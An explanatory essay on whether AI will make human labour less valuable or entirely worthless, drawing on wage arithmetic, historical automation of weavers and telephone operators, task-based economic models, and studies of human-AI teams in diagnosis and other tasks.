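# Does AI make human work less valuable or worthless? What the difference means for displaced workers

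## What it means for work to lose some or all of its value

Machines have been taking over human work for more than two centuries, and average wages have risen over that time. Some kinds of work became cheaper and others disappeared, but employers kept paying people to do other things. According to Barnett (2025) in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, most economists have drawn an optimistic lesson from this record, that automation tends to create at least as much work as it eliminates.

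Artificial intelligence may differ from earlier technologies such as the power loom, which could do little except weave, so a weaver's labour still had uses elsewhere. An AI system that matched people at nearly everything would compete for the weaver's next job too, and an employer who could get the same work from it for $2 would have no reason to pay a person $20. In *What if Labor Becomes Unnecessary* (2026), a New York Times round table with the economists David Autor, Anton Korinek and Natasha Sarin, one speaker attributed high wages to the scarcity of human workers, who were the bottleneck in the economy, and said that "being the bottleneck made us valuable." The economist Noah Smith writes in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that many technologists expect wages to fall until people can survive only on welfare paid for by the owners of the AI, though he disagrees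 with them.

People often confuse the prediction that AI will make human work cheaper with the prediction that AI will make it worth nothing. *Devalued* work still sells at a positive wage, but a lower one than before. Work is *worthless* if no employer would gain from hiring someone to do it at any wage above zero, after meeting the other costs of employing a person. A driver whose pay drops from $25 an hour to $15 has lost a good deal, but she can still trade her time for money, unlike a driver nobody would hire even at $1 an hour.

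### What sets a wage

In an invented example, Ana types up recorded interviews for an agency. She gets through 20 minutes of recording an hour, and clients pay $1.50 per minute of recording, so an hour of her work brings in $30. Employing her also costs the agency $4 an hour on top of her pay, for checking the typing, running the payroll, insuring her and finding her something to do when recordings arrive late. This *employment overhead* leaves $26. An agency that pays her more than $26 loses money on her, and one that pays her much less risks losing her to a rival that can offer a dollar more and still make a profit. Competition between employers therefore pushes her wage towards $26.

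Economists call the extra output from one more hour of work its *marginal product*, and in standard theory the wage in a competitive market equals it. If the agency already has enough typists for every recording that comes in, the marginal product of another hour of typing is zero, however good the typist is.

In real labour markets, employers can sometimes pay workers less than their marginal product. The Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* attributes slow wage growth to policies that shifted power towards employers, and little of it to technology. If Ana's agency is the only one in town, it may pay her $19 and keep the rest of the $26. The marginal product is therefore better read as a ceiling, the most an employer can pay without losing money. Stronger bargaining can raise Ana's pay from $19 towards $26,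 and a fall in the ceiling from $26 to $22 may not affect her pay if she earns $19. But if the ceiling is zero, bargaining cannot produce a lasting wage.

Machines can raise or lower the ceiling. A *substitute* replaces an hour of labour, and a *complement* makes that hour more productive. For Ana, software that sends the client a finished transcript is a substitute, while software that gives her a rough draft to correct is a complement. The same program may be both, depending on how accurate the client needs the transcript to be. *Displacement* is the loss of work to a machine that takes over tasks people were paid to do.

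Where firms can rent machines for the same job, a worker's value can also be measured in machines. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models a worker's value to a firm as the number of machines the firm could give up, without changing its output, if it had a little more of that worker's labor. A firm will bid more than the machine's rental price only if the worker's advantages over the machine outweigh the disadvantages, with each weighted by how much it matters to that firm.

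### Four levels of loss

Now suppose that transcription software improves and the price of a minute of transcript falls. Ana works as fast as before. She could earn $18 an hour in a warehouse. Working full time, she needs $8 an hour to cover food, rent and other necessities, which is her *subsistence wage*.

| Price of a minute of transcript | Value of Ana's hour | Overhead | Most an employer can pay | Position |
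|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | $30 | $4 | $26 | Starting point |
| $1.20 | $24 | $4 | $20 | Lower wage, still her best offer |
| $0.80 | $16 | $4 | $12 | Less than she could earn elsewhere |
| $0.50 | $10 | $4 | $6 | Less than she needs to live on |
| $0.15 | $3 | $4 | −$1 | No positive wage |

If typing pays $20 an hour, Ana takes a pay cut but stays. If it pays $12, she leaves for the warehouse. Her typing would still have a price at $12, and someone without the warehouse option might accept it, even though an outsider might think the software had ended her occupation. Both outcomes appear in one simulation in *Organizing Intelligence*, where pay falls for two kinds of human worker as AI improves. People whose strength is coordinating others stay employed and still earn more than they could elsewhere, while people whose strength is production leave.

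As long as Ana can earn $18 at the warehouse, she can turn down a $6 offer for typing. The $8 subsistence level becomes a problem only when every job open to her pays less than that. In comments on a blog post reproduced in *What About the Horses*, readers discuss a "biologically imposed" minimum wage. Nobody can live on less, so nobody without other means can accept less for long. A legal minimum wage has a similar effect at a higher level. If the law requires $10, the agency will not hire anyone whose typing is worth $6 to it. A jobless typist may then see little difference between work that has lost value and been priced out by the law and work that is worthless.

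At a price of 15 cents, the typing is worthless in the strict sense. Ana still produces $3 worth of transcript in an hour, but the agency would lose a dollar on that hour even if she worked for free.

Economists argued about this last case well before the current AI boom. Tyler Cowen and Jayme Lemke described a class of "zero marginal product workers", whose output might be above zero but was less than the cost of training, employing and insuring them. Bryan Caplan, quoting them in Bet On It's *Keynesianism as a ZMP Story*, countered that any worker with a positive marginal product is worth hiring if the wage is low enough. A reader commenting at Econlib (2011) suspected that the two sides meant different things by marginal product, and Ana's case supports that. Caplan's rule holds if the wage is the only cost of employing someone, but with $4 of overhead it fails for anyone who produces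 $3.

### A task, an occupation, labour in general

Ana's example has so far involved one task. The claim that AI will make work worthless may be about a single task, a whole occupation, or *labour in general*, meaning all the work a person could be paid to do. It can be clearly true of a task but false of labour in general.

Multiplication is the clearest example of work that has lost its value. A person needs about a minute to multiply two four-digit numbers. According to AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*, a smartphone does about 500 billion of these multiplications in that minute, using electricity that costs about 5,000 times less than a minute of a person's time at the median wage. The phone can therefore do a person's minute of multiplying for about one part in 2.5 quadrillion of the person's pay. No employer gains from hiring someone to multiply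 by hand, at any wage. People who can multiply still have jobs because employers hire them for other work.

An occupation is a bundle of tasks, and its value can rise or fall when a machine takes over some of them. Autor and Thompson (2026) argue in *Beyond Job Displacement* that removing an occupation's simpler tasks tends to raise pay for the experts who remain, while removing its hardest tasks lets more people do the job and tends to lower pay. The number of jobs is a separate matter. Jason Furman once ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers, which had a staff of about 35. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026), he says he thinks about ten people with AI could now do most of what it did. This is one former manager's judgement, and he says the essay has almost no data in it. If he is right, most of the posts would go but the occupation would survive. The work of the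 ten who stay may well be worth more than before, but recent graduates would lose the beginner's work that could have taught them the trade.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *What Will Remain for People to Do*, Daniel Susskind describes "task encroachment", in which machines gradually and unpredictably take over more of what people do. He points out that machines have already taken over tasks that experts thought were safe. But losing many tasks would not make all labour worthless unless people had no other work to sell, including kinds of work nobody sells yet. The claim that it will become worthless therefore depends on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, defines as technology able to substitute for human workers in all labour tasks, including physical work and any new tasks that might appear later.

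*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) presents a formal model in which workers lose every task they used to do but still earn some wage. Once AI is productive enough, the workers it can replace stop making final goods and all move to building the AI, where their wage equals their marginal product. The model assumes that the AI industry has a use for these workers, which may not be true of displaced typists, for example.

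### What the value is measured in

A wage in dollars is a poor guide to how well off a worker is when prices are changing. Say Ana's pay drops from $26 to $20, but machines make the goods she buys 40% cheaper. Her $20 then buys about what $33 used to, and she is better off. If the goods cost only 10% less, her $20 buys about what $22 used to, and she is worse off. Economists call this purchasing power the *real wage*. AI could lower a worker's pay in dollars and still raise their real wage, and much of the optimistic case depends on that happening.

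Output can also be a misleading measure of what work is worth. If software lets Ana transcribe 100 minutes of recording in an hour, five times her old speed, but the price falls to 15 cents a minute, her hour brings in $15, half of what it did before. *What About The Horses?* (Tabarrok, 2025) makes the general point that people working alongside AI may produce more, but the price of what they produce can fall by a larger factor. Her unaided typing would be worthless at 15 cents a minute, but with the software an agency can pay her up to $11 an hour, so her work has lost only some of its value.

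A third measure is the *labour share*, the fraction of national income that goes to workers. It can fall while every worker gets richer, because output can grow faster than pay. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) presents a model in which this happens across the plausible range of how easily firms can substitute AI for labour. In the model, the labour share falls once substitution is fairly easy, but wages fall only if it is easier than any existing estimate suggests. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* treats wages and the labour share separately for the same reason, and allows that wages might rise even once machines can do everything people can. So a forecast that the labour share will collapse does not by itself imply that anyone's work will become worthless, or even less valuable.

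None of these standards measures a person's worth. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) calls it a mistake to equate human worth with market demand for labour. It explains that the mistake is easy to make because most households have relied on wages for their share of what the economy produces, and occupations have given people status, identity and a daily routine.

Wages are only one source of income. People can also live on dividends, public benefits or charity, and Barnett says explicitly that he is not predicting starvation when he predicts very low wages. In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, Anton Korinek and Megan Juelfs find that a planner who wanted the greatest total well-being would phase out work as machines earned more and labour earned less, starting with people who produce little and don't enjoy their jobs. But they add that if wages fall a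 long way, avoiding mass misery will require some way of distributing income other than the labour market. Wage models can't settle whether anyone will provide it, because that is a political question.

### The exchange of early 2025

A series of blog posts at the start of 2025 made the difference between devalued and worthless work explicit. On 9 January Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes the economics blog Maximum Progress, published *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*. He argued that even an AI better than people at every task would be limited by the supply of chips, data centres and electricity. It would therefore make sense to reserve that capacity for its best uses and buy other things from humans, who would always have something to sell. This argument relies on *comparative advantage*, which belongs to whoever gives up least by doing a task.

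Two replies followed that month. In *AI #99*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, called the argument valid within its bounds. But he saw no reason to expect the value of human labour to be much above zero, let alone enough to cover a person's upkeep, and he noted that there are already workers nobody would hire at $0. On 24 January, Barnett similarly argued that comparative advantage shows that trade benefits both sides, but is fully consistent with wages too low to buy food.

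Tabarrok replied on 6 February in *What About The Horses?*, whose title refers to the horses that engines replaced. He noted that both critics basically accepted his literal claim but disputed whether the pay would be enough to live on. He thought it would be, because technology, investment and spending by AI's owners would support human wages, though he acknowledged that higher wages are not guaranteed.

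In Ana's terms, Tabarrok's first post denied that labour in general would end up at −$1, and his critics replied that it might end up at $6. Both can be right. Much of the later writing still leans towards one of these questions or the other. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, concludes that with AGI, wages converge on what the computing power needed to do the same work would be worth in its best other use. That wage is positive, but not necessarily enough to live on comfortably. Hendrickson (2026), in *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?*, again uses comparative advantage to answer the fear that machines will do everything. *On comparative advantage and AGI* had already replied that no law of economics ensures as many jobs as there are people who want them, or that the jobs will pay above any given threshold.

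## What earlier automation did to the work it replaced

Historically, automation has been worse for particular kinds of work than for labour in general. People who lost their work to machines often fared badly while the economy around them grew.

### The hand-loom weavers

In eighteenth-century England, cloth-making took place largely in cottages, where women spun yarn on wheels and weavers made it into cloth on hand looms. According to *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen, 2017), the wool trade employed most of the country's women as spinners by 1770. Spinning machines then lowered the price of yarn so much that women stopped spinning at home. Allen calls this the first large-scale technological unemployment. Home spinning became nearly worthless in the strict sense, because a woman with a wheel could still make yarn but hardly anyone would gain by paying her for it.

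Spinning machines increased the demand for weavers, because people still had to weave the cheap yarn the machines made. The number of hand-loom weavers in the British cotton industry rose from about 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. Allen estimates that from 1793 to 1817 they earned on average 93% more than they would have if their pay had stayed at its old level of about 70% of a building labourer's wage.

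High pay also made it profitable to replace hand weavers with a fairly poor machine. William Horrocks's power loom of 1802 sent the shuttle across the cloth 35 times a minute on average, while a good hand weaver managed 65. But a factory could run the loom for 12 to 14 hours a day, the women who operated it earned less than hand weavers, and a new machine for preparing the yarn let one person mind two looms. Allen calculates that if hand weavers had still earned their old pay, a power loom would have needed about 70 passes a minute to compete, a speed engineers did not reach until around 1820.

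Power looms then kept improving, to about 100 passes a minute by 1836 and 200 by 1860, and the price of cloth fell. The weaver bore most of the loss, because a manufacturer could pay him only out of what remained after buying the yarn and covering other costs. In Allen's figures for a standard cotton cloth, a piece sold for about 300 pence during the good years and contained about 189 pence worth of yarn, which left 111 pence for the weaver and the manufacturer. At a price of 245 pence, only 56 pence would have remained, so an 18% fall in the price of cloth would have halved the money available to pay for weaving it.

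| Year | Hand-loom weavers | Power looms | Cloth woven by power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 240,000 | 14,150 | 10% |
| 1832 | 227,000 | 100,000 | 55% |
| 1845 | 60,000 | 225,000 | 95% |
| 1860 | 10,000 | 400,000 | 100% |

Hand weavers' wages collapsed in the 1820s, but most of their jobs disappeared in the 1830s and 1840s, so for years more than 200,000 people kept doing work that had lost much of its value. Weavers and building labourers had earned about the same in 1770, but by the middle of the century weavers earned only enough for bare subsistence, and building labourers earned three to four times as much. The 10,000 weavers who remained in 1860 were presumably still selling their cloth for something. Hand weaving lost value gradually, over decades, before it became nearly worthless.

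Low pay can preserve a trade that machines could replace. Power looms could weave linen with only minor changes, but in the 1840s weavers in Ulster still made it by hand, because a man there would work for about a shilling a day. Manufacturers brought in power looms in large numbers only when wages rose, after the famine had killed many people and driven others abroad.

The total number of weaving jobs can hide what happened to individual weavers. Bessen (2016) notes in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* that machines took over 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century, yet the number of weaving jobs grew because people bought so much more cloth once it was cheap. But the people in the new jobs were often not the ones who had lost the old jobs. In Allen's account, the mills hired women to run the power looms, and the men at the hand looms lost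 their living. A weaver's prospects depended on whether he could get one of the new jobs and what it paid.

### The telephone operators

In 1920, a young woman at a switchboard usually connected each local phone call in the United States by plugging wires into jacks. Over the next twenty years AT&T, then the country's largest employer, put mechanical switches into more than half of the telephone network, which let customers dial their own calls. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, traced what happened to the operators and to the young women who would otherwise have become operators.

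Feigenbaum and Gross's method relies on similar towns having switched to dialling at different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, and Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, switched in March 1939. They compared 261 smaller cities before and after the switch with thousands that had not switched by 1940. In the cities that switched, the number of young women working as operators fell immediately by 50% to 80%. Connecting local calls by hand had become worthless there. Because the phone company usually converted a city all at once, operators did not go through the long decline in pay that weavers did.

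The economists used family-history records to find the women in the next census, even if they had married and changed their names. They compared each operator with women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhood. Ten years later, women whose exchanges had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators, a drop of about a third. Operators over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Among the women who still had jobs, those from switched cities were in occupations that paid about 5% less than the occupations of operators elsewhere. The 5% is a rough guide to their loss, since it is based on the typical pay of each occupation in 1940 and not on what each woman earned.

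In a government survey from the time, 18 of 78 displaced operators in two cities were back with the telephone company a year later, and 33 had found jobs in other industries, mostly in shops, in offices and on private switchboards. Many had been unemployed for a time and then earned less.

Women who came of age after the switch did much better. Feigenbaum and Gross found no fall in the share of young women who had jobs. About 1.5 in every 100 working young women would otherwise have been operators, and growth in secretarial and restaurant work roughly made up for those lost jobs. Women in their early twenties tended to move into office jobs that paid about as well. Teenagers more often became waitresses, and the typical pay of their occupations fell by about 2%. The wage data are too thin to rule out changes of 10% in either direction.

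The same machine therefore had quite different effects on people only a few years apart in age. The loss fell mainly on women who had already built a working life around the switchboard. Operators held only about 2% of jobs for young women, which also helped the labour market adjust. The adjustment was weaker in manufacturing cities and in places where the Great Depression had cut demand, which suggests that it depended on other employers wanting to hire.

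### How rarely a whole occupation disappears

Occupations disappear completely much less often than tasks do. Bessen checked which of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census had disappeared by 2010, and could attribute only one loss, that of elevator operators, largely to automation. Fox News, in *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950*, reports that he found the others disappeared because demand for them fell (32 occupations) or because technology made them obsolete (five).

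The count excludes occupations that disappeared for reasons other than automation. Bessen attributes the loss of boarding-house keepers to falling demand and the loss of telegraph operators to obsolescence, because no machine took over their tasks. That distinction might not have mattered to an unemployed telegraph operator. The count also misses losses within occupations that survived, such as telephone operators, fewer and fewer of whom connected local calls after 1950.

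Bessen distinguishes complete from partial automation. If a machine does an entire job, employment in that job must fall. If it does most of the job, employment can rise, because the product gets cheaper and people may buy so much more of it that producers need more workers. In 2013 the researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne judged 37 occupations, including accountants, to be fully automatable with the technology of the day, but three years later Bessen found that none had been fully automated. He does not claim that partial automation always adds jobs. In a shorter column on the same research, he notes that demand for cloth eventually became less responsive to lower prices, and further improvements in weaving then cut jobs.

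### Why labour in general kept its value

The economist David Ricardo worried about this problem around 1820. According to Liu (2025), in *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?*, Ricardo at first thought that machinery would help everyone. He expected goods to become cheaper, people to spend what they saved on other things, and other industries to hire the workers who had lost their jobs.

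Ricardo changed his mind about machinery after separating a country's net income, which is profits and rents, from its gross income, which also includes wages. In an invented example, a mill produces £100 of cloth, pays £80 in wages and keeps £20. With a new machine, it produces £60 of cloth, pays £30 in wages and keeps £30. The owner gains £10 and so would buy the machine, but workers lose £50 in wages. Ricardo thought the owner's extra spending, on servants for example, could create some new jobs, but he saw no guarantee that it would create enough.

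In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, said Ricardo correctly predicted that machines would take over the work he had in mind. But Ricardo did not foresee that people would spend their savings on services that hardly existed in his day. As a result, the share of Americans of prime working age with a job was close to its record high in 2026.

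Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have developed a model that explains how both things can happen. It treats the economy as a long list of tasks, each of which goes to people or to machines, whichever can do it more cheaply. In the simplest version, buyers spend the same amount on every task. The labour share is then

labour share = tasks done by people ÷ all tasks,

and the average wage is the labour share multiplied by output per hour of work. Suppose there are 100 tasks, people do 60 of them, and an hour of work goes with $50 of output. Workers then receive 60% of income, and the wage is $30.

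Now machines take over six of the tasks. The labour share falls to 54%, and if output stayed the same the wage would fall to $27. This is the *displacement effect*. But firms adopted the machines to save money, and lower costs mean cheaper products and more demand for everything, including the 54 tasks people still do. This is the *productivity effect*. Output per hour has to rise by about 11%, to $55.56, to bring the wage back to $30. If it rises by 20%, the wage reaches $32.40. If the machines are barely cheaper than the people they replaced and output rises by only 5%, the wage drops to $28.35. Machines that save firms a little money can therefore be worse for wages than machines that save them a lot.

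*Artificial Intelligence, Automation and Work* describes two more forces that raise wages. When machines become more useful, firms invest in more of them, so each hour of work has more equipment behind it. Engineers also improve the machines in tasks that are already automated, which economists call the *deepening* of automation. A faster power loom displaces few weavers if slower power looms have already replaced them, but it makes cloth cheaper.

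In this version of the model, none of these forces brings the labour share back to 60%, because people still do only 54 tasks out of 100. The share does return to 60% if firms invent 15 new tasks that only people can do, because people then do 69 tasks out of 115. Allen, who applies the model to the Industrial Revolution, argues that firms might invent such tasks because automation pushes wages down, and a firm can profit by finding new uses for cheaper labour. He thinks that new, more productive jobs probably caused the rise in British real wages that began around the 1840s, after decades of stagnation.

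Feigenbaum and Gross looked at possible explanations for why young women's employment held up after mechanical switching replaced telephone operators. The new technology did little to raise productivity and created few related jobs for women. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in industries that had not employed secretaries before. This looks like new work, though the economists infer it by ruling out other explanations and could not observe employers inventing the tasks.

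Restrepo surveys the wider evidence and finds broad qualitative support for the displacement effect and for the model's main predictions. The equal-spending assumption is a simplification. If people spend a smaller share of their income on a product once machines make it cheap, more of their money goes to other tasks, and the labour share falls by less than the simple formula implies.

### Has the labour share fallen?

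Optimists often cite the labour share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers. In his January 2025 post, Tabarrok wrote that this share has been 50% to 60% for at least 200 years, even though machines have taken over almost every task people did in 1800. He concluded that workers' share of income need not vanish even if AI automates most of today's tasks. In the model's terms, people must have gained new tasks about as fast as they lost old ones.

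Labor's share of income seems to have slipped in recent decades, but economists disagree about whether the fall is real. Tabarrok attributes it to bad measurement, because employers now pay workers more in health insurance and pensions, which the figures can miss. Imas likewise told Patel that the accounting rules have changed and that one study holding them constant found no decline. *A Task Based Approach to Inequality* (2024) treats the decline as real and links it to faster automation over the past 30 years and a slowdown in technologies that complement people. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Acemoglu and Restrepo traced slower employment growth in the United States to similar changes. Displacement had sped up, especially in manufacturing, while new tasks appeared more slowly and productivity grew less than before.

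Patel put labour's current share at about 60%, so either side could be right without labour being close to worthless. The dispute matters more for the future. If Tabarrok is right, new tasks have continued to balance lost ones even with the spread of computers. If Acemoglu and Restrepo are right, the balance can shift towards machines for decades at a time, and the long stable period depended on which technologies people happened to invent.

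### What would be different about AI

In the same interview, Imas remarked that machines have already taken over some production completely. Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, answered that no production is fully automated yet when the whole supply chain is counted, including the labour that went into building the machines. By that measure, about half of the value of computers and electronics made in the United States still goes to workers, and that share has been very stable. An elevator without an operator still depends on people to make its parts, install it and repair it.

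Trammell expects AI to change that for at least some products, with machines making the machines at every stage. He does not think this determines what happens to labour overall. People might soon have all they want of the automated goods and spend the rest of their income on services from other people. He thinks it more likely that they will keep finding new automated things to buy, in which case the share of income going to workers would shrink.

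Earlier automation also affected a narrower range of work. Building labourers' wages rose steadily while weavers' wages fell, and many women who might have been telephone operators became typists instead. An AI system that could also do the building and the typing would leave displaced workers with fewer other jobs to move into.

AI could also stop new tasks from creating new jobs. In the example above, 15 new tasks restored the labour share to 60% because only people could do them. If machines could do all 15 from the start, people would have 54 tasks out of 115, or 47%, a lower share than before the new tasks were invented. Falling wages would still give firms a reason to look for new uses for people, but a firm that found one would compare the cost of hiring people with the cost of using a machine. The labour share's stability over two centuries is weak evidence about this case, because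 no machine in that time could take over new work as readily as a person could learn it.

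## How a machine's cost and quality set the price of a task

A firm choosing between a person and a machine considers the price of each, the quality of their work, and the cost of employing a person beyond the wage. The same comparison sets the price of work people already do.

Suppose an online shop needs its product pages in another language. A machine will translate them for 1 cent a word, including any checking its output needs. That 1 cent is the *replacement cost*. The shop will pay a human translator more than 1 cent a word only if her version is better, and it will pay her less if her version is worse. Let c be the replacement cost of a unit of work, g the extra a buyer would pay for the human version (negative if it is worse), h the number of units a person completes in an hour, and k the employment overhead per hour. The most an employer can pay is then

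value of an hour = h(c + g) − k.

The table applies this to a translator who does 500 words an hour and has an overhead of $8 an hour.

| Machine's price per word (c) | Extra for the human version (g) | Her hour brings in | After $8 overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | 3 cents | $40 | $32 |
| 1 cent | 3 cents | $20 | $12 |
| 0 | 3 cents | $15 | $7 |
| 1 cent | 0 | $5 | −$3 |
| 1 cent | −0.5 cents | $2.50 | −$5.50 |

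In the first three rows, the machine gets cheaper while buyers keep paying 3 cents more for her version. The most she can earn drops from $32 to $12, but she could still earn up to $7 if the machine were free, so cheaper machines alone make her work less valuable but not worthless.

Her work becomes worthless when the machine also catches up in quality. At g = 0 an hour of her work brings in $5, less than her $8 overhead, so she is in the same position as Ana at 15 cents a minute. In the last row buyers prefer the machine's version, and her loss is larger.

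If buyers value her version at less than k/h, here 1.6 cents a word, nobody gains from employing her. A translator who translates 250 words an hour needs 3.2 cents a word, so as the price falls, the slower worker becomes unemployable first.

Some buyers also value the human version more than others do. A law firm might pay a large premium for a person to translate a contract, while the shop pays none for its product pages. An hour of translation that is worthless to the shop can therefore still be well paid at the law firm. But if many translators switch from product pages to contracts, they will compete with one another and push the premium down.

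### What it costs to employ a person

Like Ana's $4, the translator's $8 covers costs such as checking, payroll and time spent waiting for work. Mistakes that reach the client reduce g instead, because a buyer who expects them will pay less.

Liability can work for or against the worker. An employer who is liable for her mistakes will buy insurance or bear the risk, which raises k. But buyers also like to have somebody to hold responsible. In his interview with Patel, Imas said that a lawyer's client needs someone to stand behind the work, and that licensing rules will keep people in some jobs however well machines can do them. If the law forbids the machine's version, the machine's price no longer limits what the lawyer can charge. Trammell expected these protections to be temporary, because political institutions have changed many times and more efficient AI-run ones would probably outcompete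 the rest.

Patel argued that overhead could grow as AI improves, even if people stay as capable as they are now. Firms would design production around AI systems that think thousands of times faster than people and communicate in a form people cannot follow. Suppose the shop's software can write, illustrate and publish a product page in two minutes, but the page has to wait an hour for the translator. If the delay costs the shop $10 in lost sales, her overhead rises from $8 to $18, and what she could earn falls from $12 to $2. If the delay costs $15, her work is worthless, even though her skill and the price and quality of the machine's translation haven't changed.

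Unreliable work causes a similar problem. Patel referred to the O-ring theory of production, which deals with products that one bad component can ruin and is named after the part whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Suppose a $100 product goes through ten steps, a mistake at any step ruins it, and machines get each step right 99.9% of the time. About 99% of the products will be good. If a person who is right 95% of the time takes over one step, that falls to about 94%, and the firm loses an average of nearly $5 per product before wages. Trammell pointed out that a firm might therefore not want a person even for the last tenth of a job, since that person could reduce the quality or speed of the whole job.

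Under this theory, people are often still worth hiring. An AI system may draft most contracts well, but a company that could go bankrupt because of one bad clause has good reason to keep paying a lawyer.

### When a person makes the result worse

Many people hope to keep their jobs by working alongside the machine. The employer then pays for the machine's output anyway, so c drops out of the calculation. The person's hour is worth hg − k, where g is now the value of her improvements to each unit. An editor who improves nothing adds no value, and one who makes the output worse has a *negative contribution*, so an employer would do better without her even if she worked for free and needed no managing.

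*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, it expressed the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.23.

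The result depended on which was better to begin with. If people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. If the AI was better, adding people made the result worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Two tasks from one of the experiments show both patterns:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in images | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

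A website that paid people to make the final decision on the AI's verdicts about hotel reviews would get four more wrong out of every hundred than if it used the AI alone. Vaccaro and her co-authors suspect that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the AI. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision.

Most of those experiments used AI that predated current chatbots, so the finding might be out of date. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis with studies of generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the results. They gathered 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI still did better than people alone, by 0.53, and still did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.35.

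The second figure is much less secure than the first, because only 54 of the experiments tested the AI alone. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduces the shortfall to 0.20. The figure also includes cases where the person was better than the AI, so it does not measure negative contribution directly. Results varied widely between studies, and people and AI did better together when they handled separate parts of the task. A person who would worsen the AI's answers by second-guessing them might still be useful doing something else.

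Recent medical trials mostly follow the same pattern. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), 97 participants, most of them fully qualified doctors, read descriptions of difficult kidney cases. Without AI, participants included the right diagnosis in their top three 37.2% of the time. Those who saw a suggestion from OpenAI's GPT-5 did so 57.5% of the time, but GPT-5 alone scored 77.1%.

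Most of that gap came from good advice the doctors did not take. In 178 cases the doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's was right, and doctors corrected only 85 of them. Wrong advice turned only one of 69 correct answers into a wrong one. Doctors did much better with GPT-5 than alone, but on this test a hospital that already had GPT-5's answers would have made them less accurate by having doctors review them. The test covers only part of a doctor's work. Bentegeac and colleagues note that the written cases came with the relevant information already selected, whereas doctors have to find it themselves with real patients.

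A smaller trial found the opposite. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026) had 34 medical students use ChatGPT-4o on three cases each, while 34 others used only ordinary sources such as websites. The students with ChatGPT gave the right main diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the other students and 71.6% for ChatGPT alone. Their lead over ChatGPT alone was six correct answers out of 102, but it was wider when the right diagnosis could be any of the top five suggestions (91.2% compared with 72.5%). They took 505 seconds per case, compared with 287 for the other students, perhaps partly because they had to answer each case both before and after using ChatGPT. If people need that much extra time to improve on ChatGPT's answers, the improvement may not be worth the cost.

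In one of the three cases, ChatGPT usually gave the wrong answer, and the share of students with the right diagnosis fell from 73.5% before they used it to 52.9% afterwards. Across clinical medicine, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found that clinicians using AI did not consistently do better than AI alone, though they call the evidence preliminary.

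The average result has therefore held, though it may reflect the experiments as much as the people in them. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. In a typical study, people did about 30 trials in one sitting and never found out which answers were right, so they had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. Combinations fell short by 0.17 in studies without this feedback and came out ahead by 0.12 in studies with it. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and no study gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others to test its effect. Workers who see the results of their decisions might learn to add more than these averages imply. But in many jobs the results arrive late or never, and Berger and colleagues warn that delayed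 or unclear feedback makes learning harder.

### A hiring rule that includes teamwork

The formula treats the translator as if she worked alone, but in most firms one person's work affects other people's. *Organizing Intelligence*, whose authors are Imas, Andrew Koh and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, takes this into account with a rule for when firms stop employing people. Under the model's assumptions, no firm hires anyone if

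best relative task productivity + coordination contribution ≤ outside wage ÷ machine rental cost.

The first term is the person's output as a fraction of the machine's, in the task where the person compares best with the machine. The second is the difference between the person's and the machine's ability to make co-workers more productive, multiplied by the natural logarithm of one plus the size of the best machine-only firm. Coordination matters more in a larger firm because there are more co-workers to help or hinder. The outside wage is what the person could get without taking the job.

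In one of the paper's examples, AI is twice as productive as a person at every task. If a machine rents for $20 an hour and the person could make $12 elsewhere (amounts added for illustration), a machine-only firm would offer $10, half the machine's price, for the person's task skills alone, and the person would turn it down. But people in this example coordinate better than AI, scoring 0.95 to its 0.80, which raises the offer by $2.75 to $12.75. When the AI's score reaches 0.90, the advantage adds only $1.61, so the offer drops to $11.61 and the person goes elsewhere.

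The person in that example has left the industry, but her work there still has a price. In this model, a low task score can never make work worthless by itself, because a person who is a hundredth as productive as a machine is still worth a hundredth of its rent. Poor coordination can make work worthless. If a person scores 0.75 and a machine scores 0.99, the same formula gives an offer of about −$9, because the person would slow down so much of a large firm. This is possible because the model doesn't assume that a firm's output rises whenever someone joins. Here the cost of a badly fitting worker grows with the firm, whereas the $8 overhead in the translator's case stays the same.

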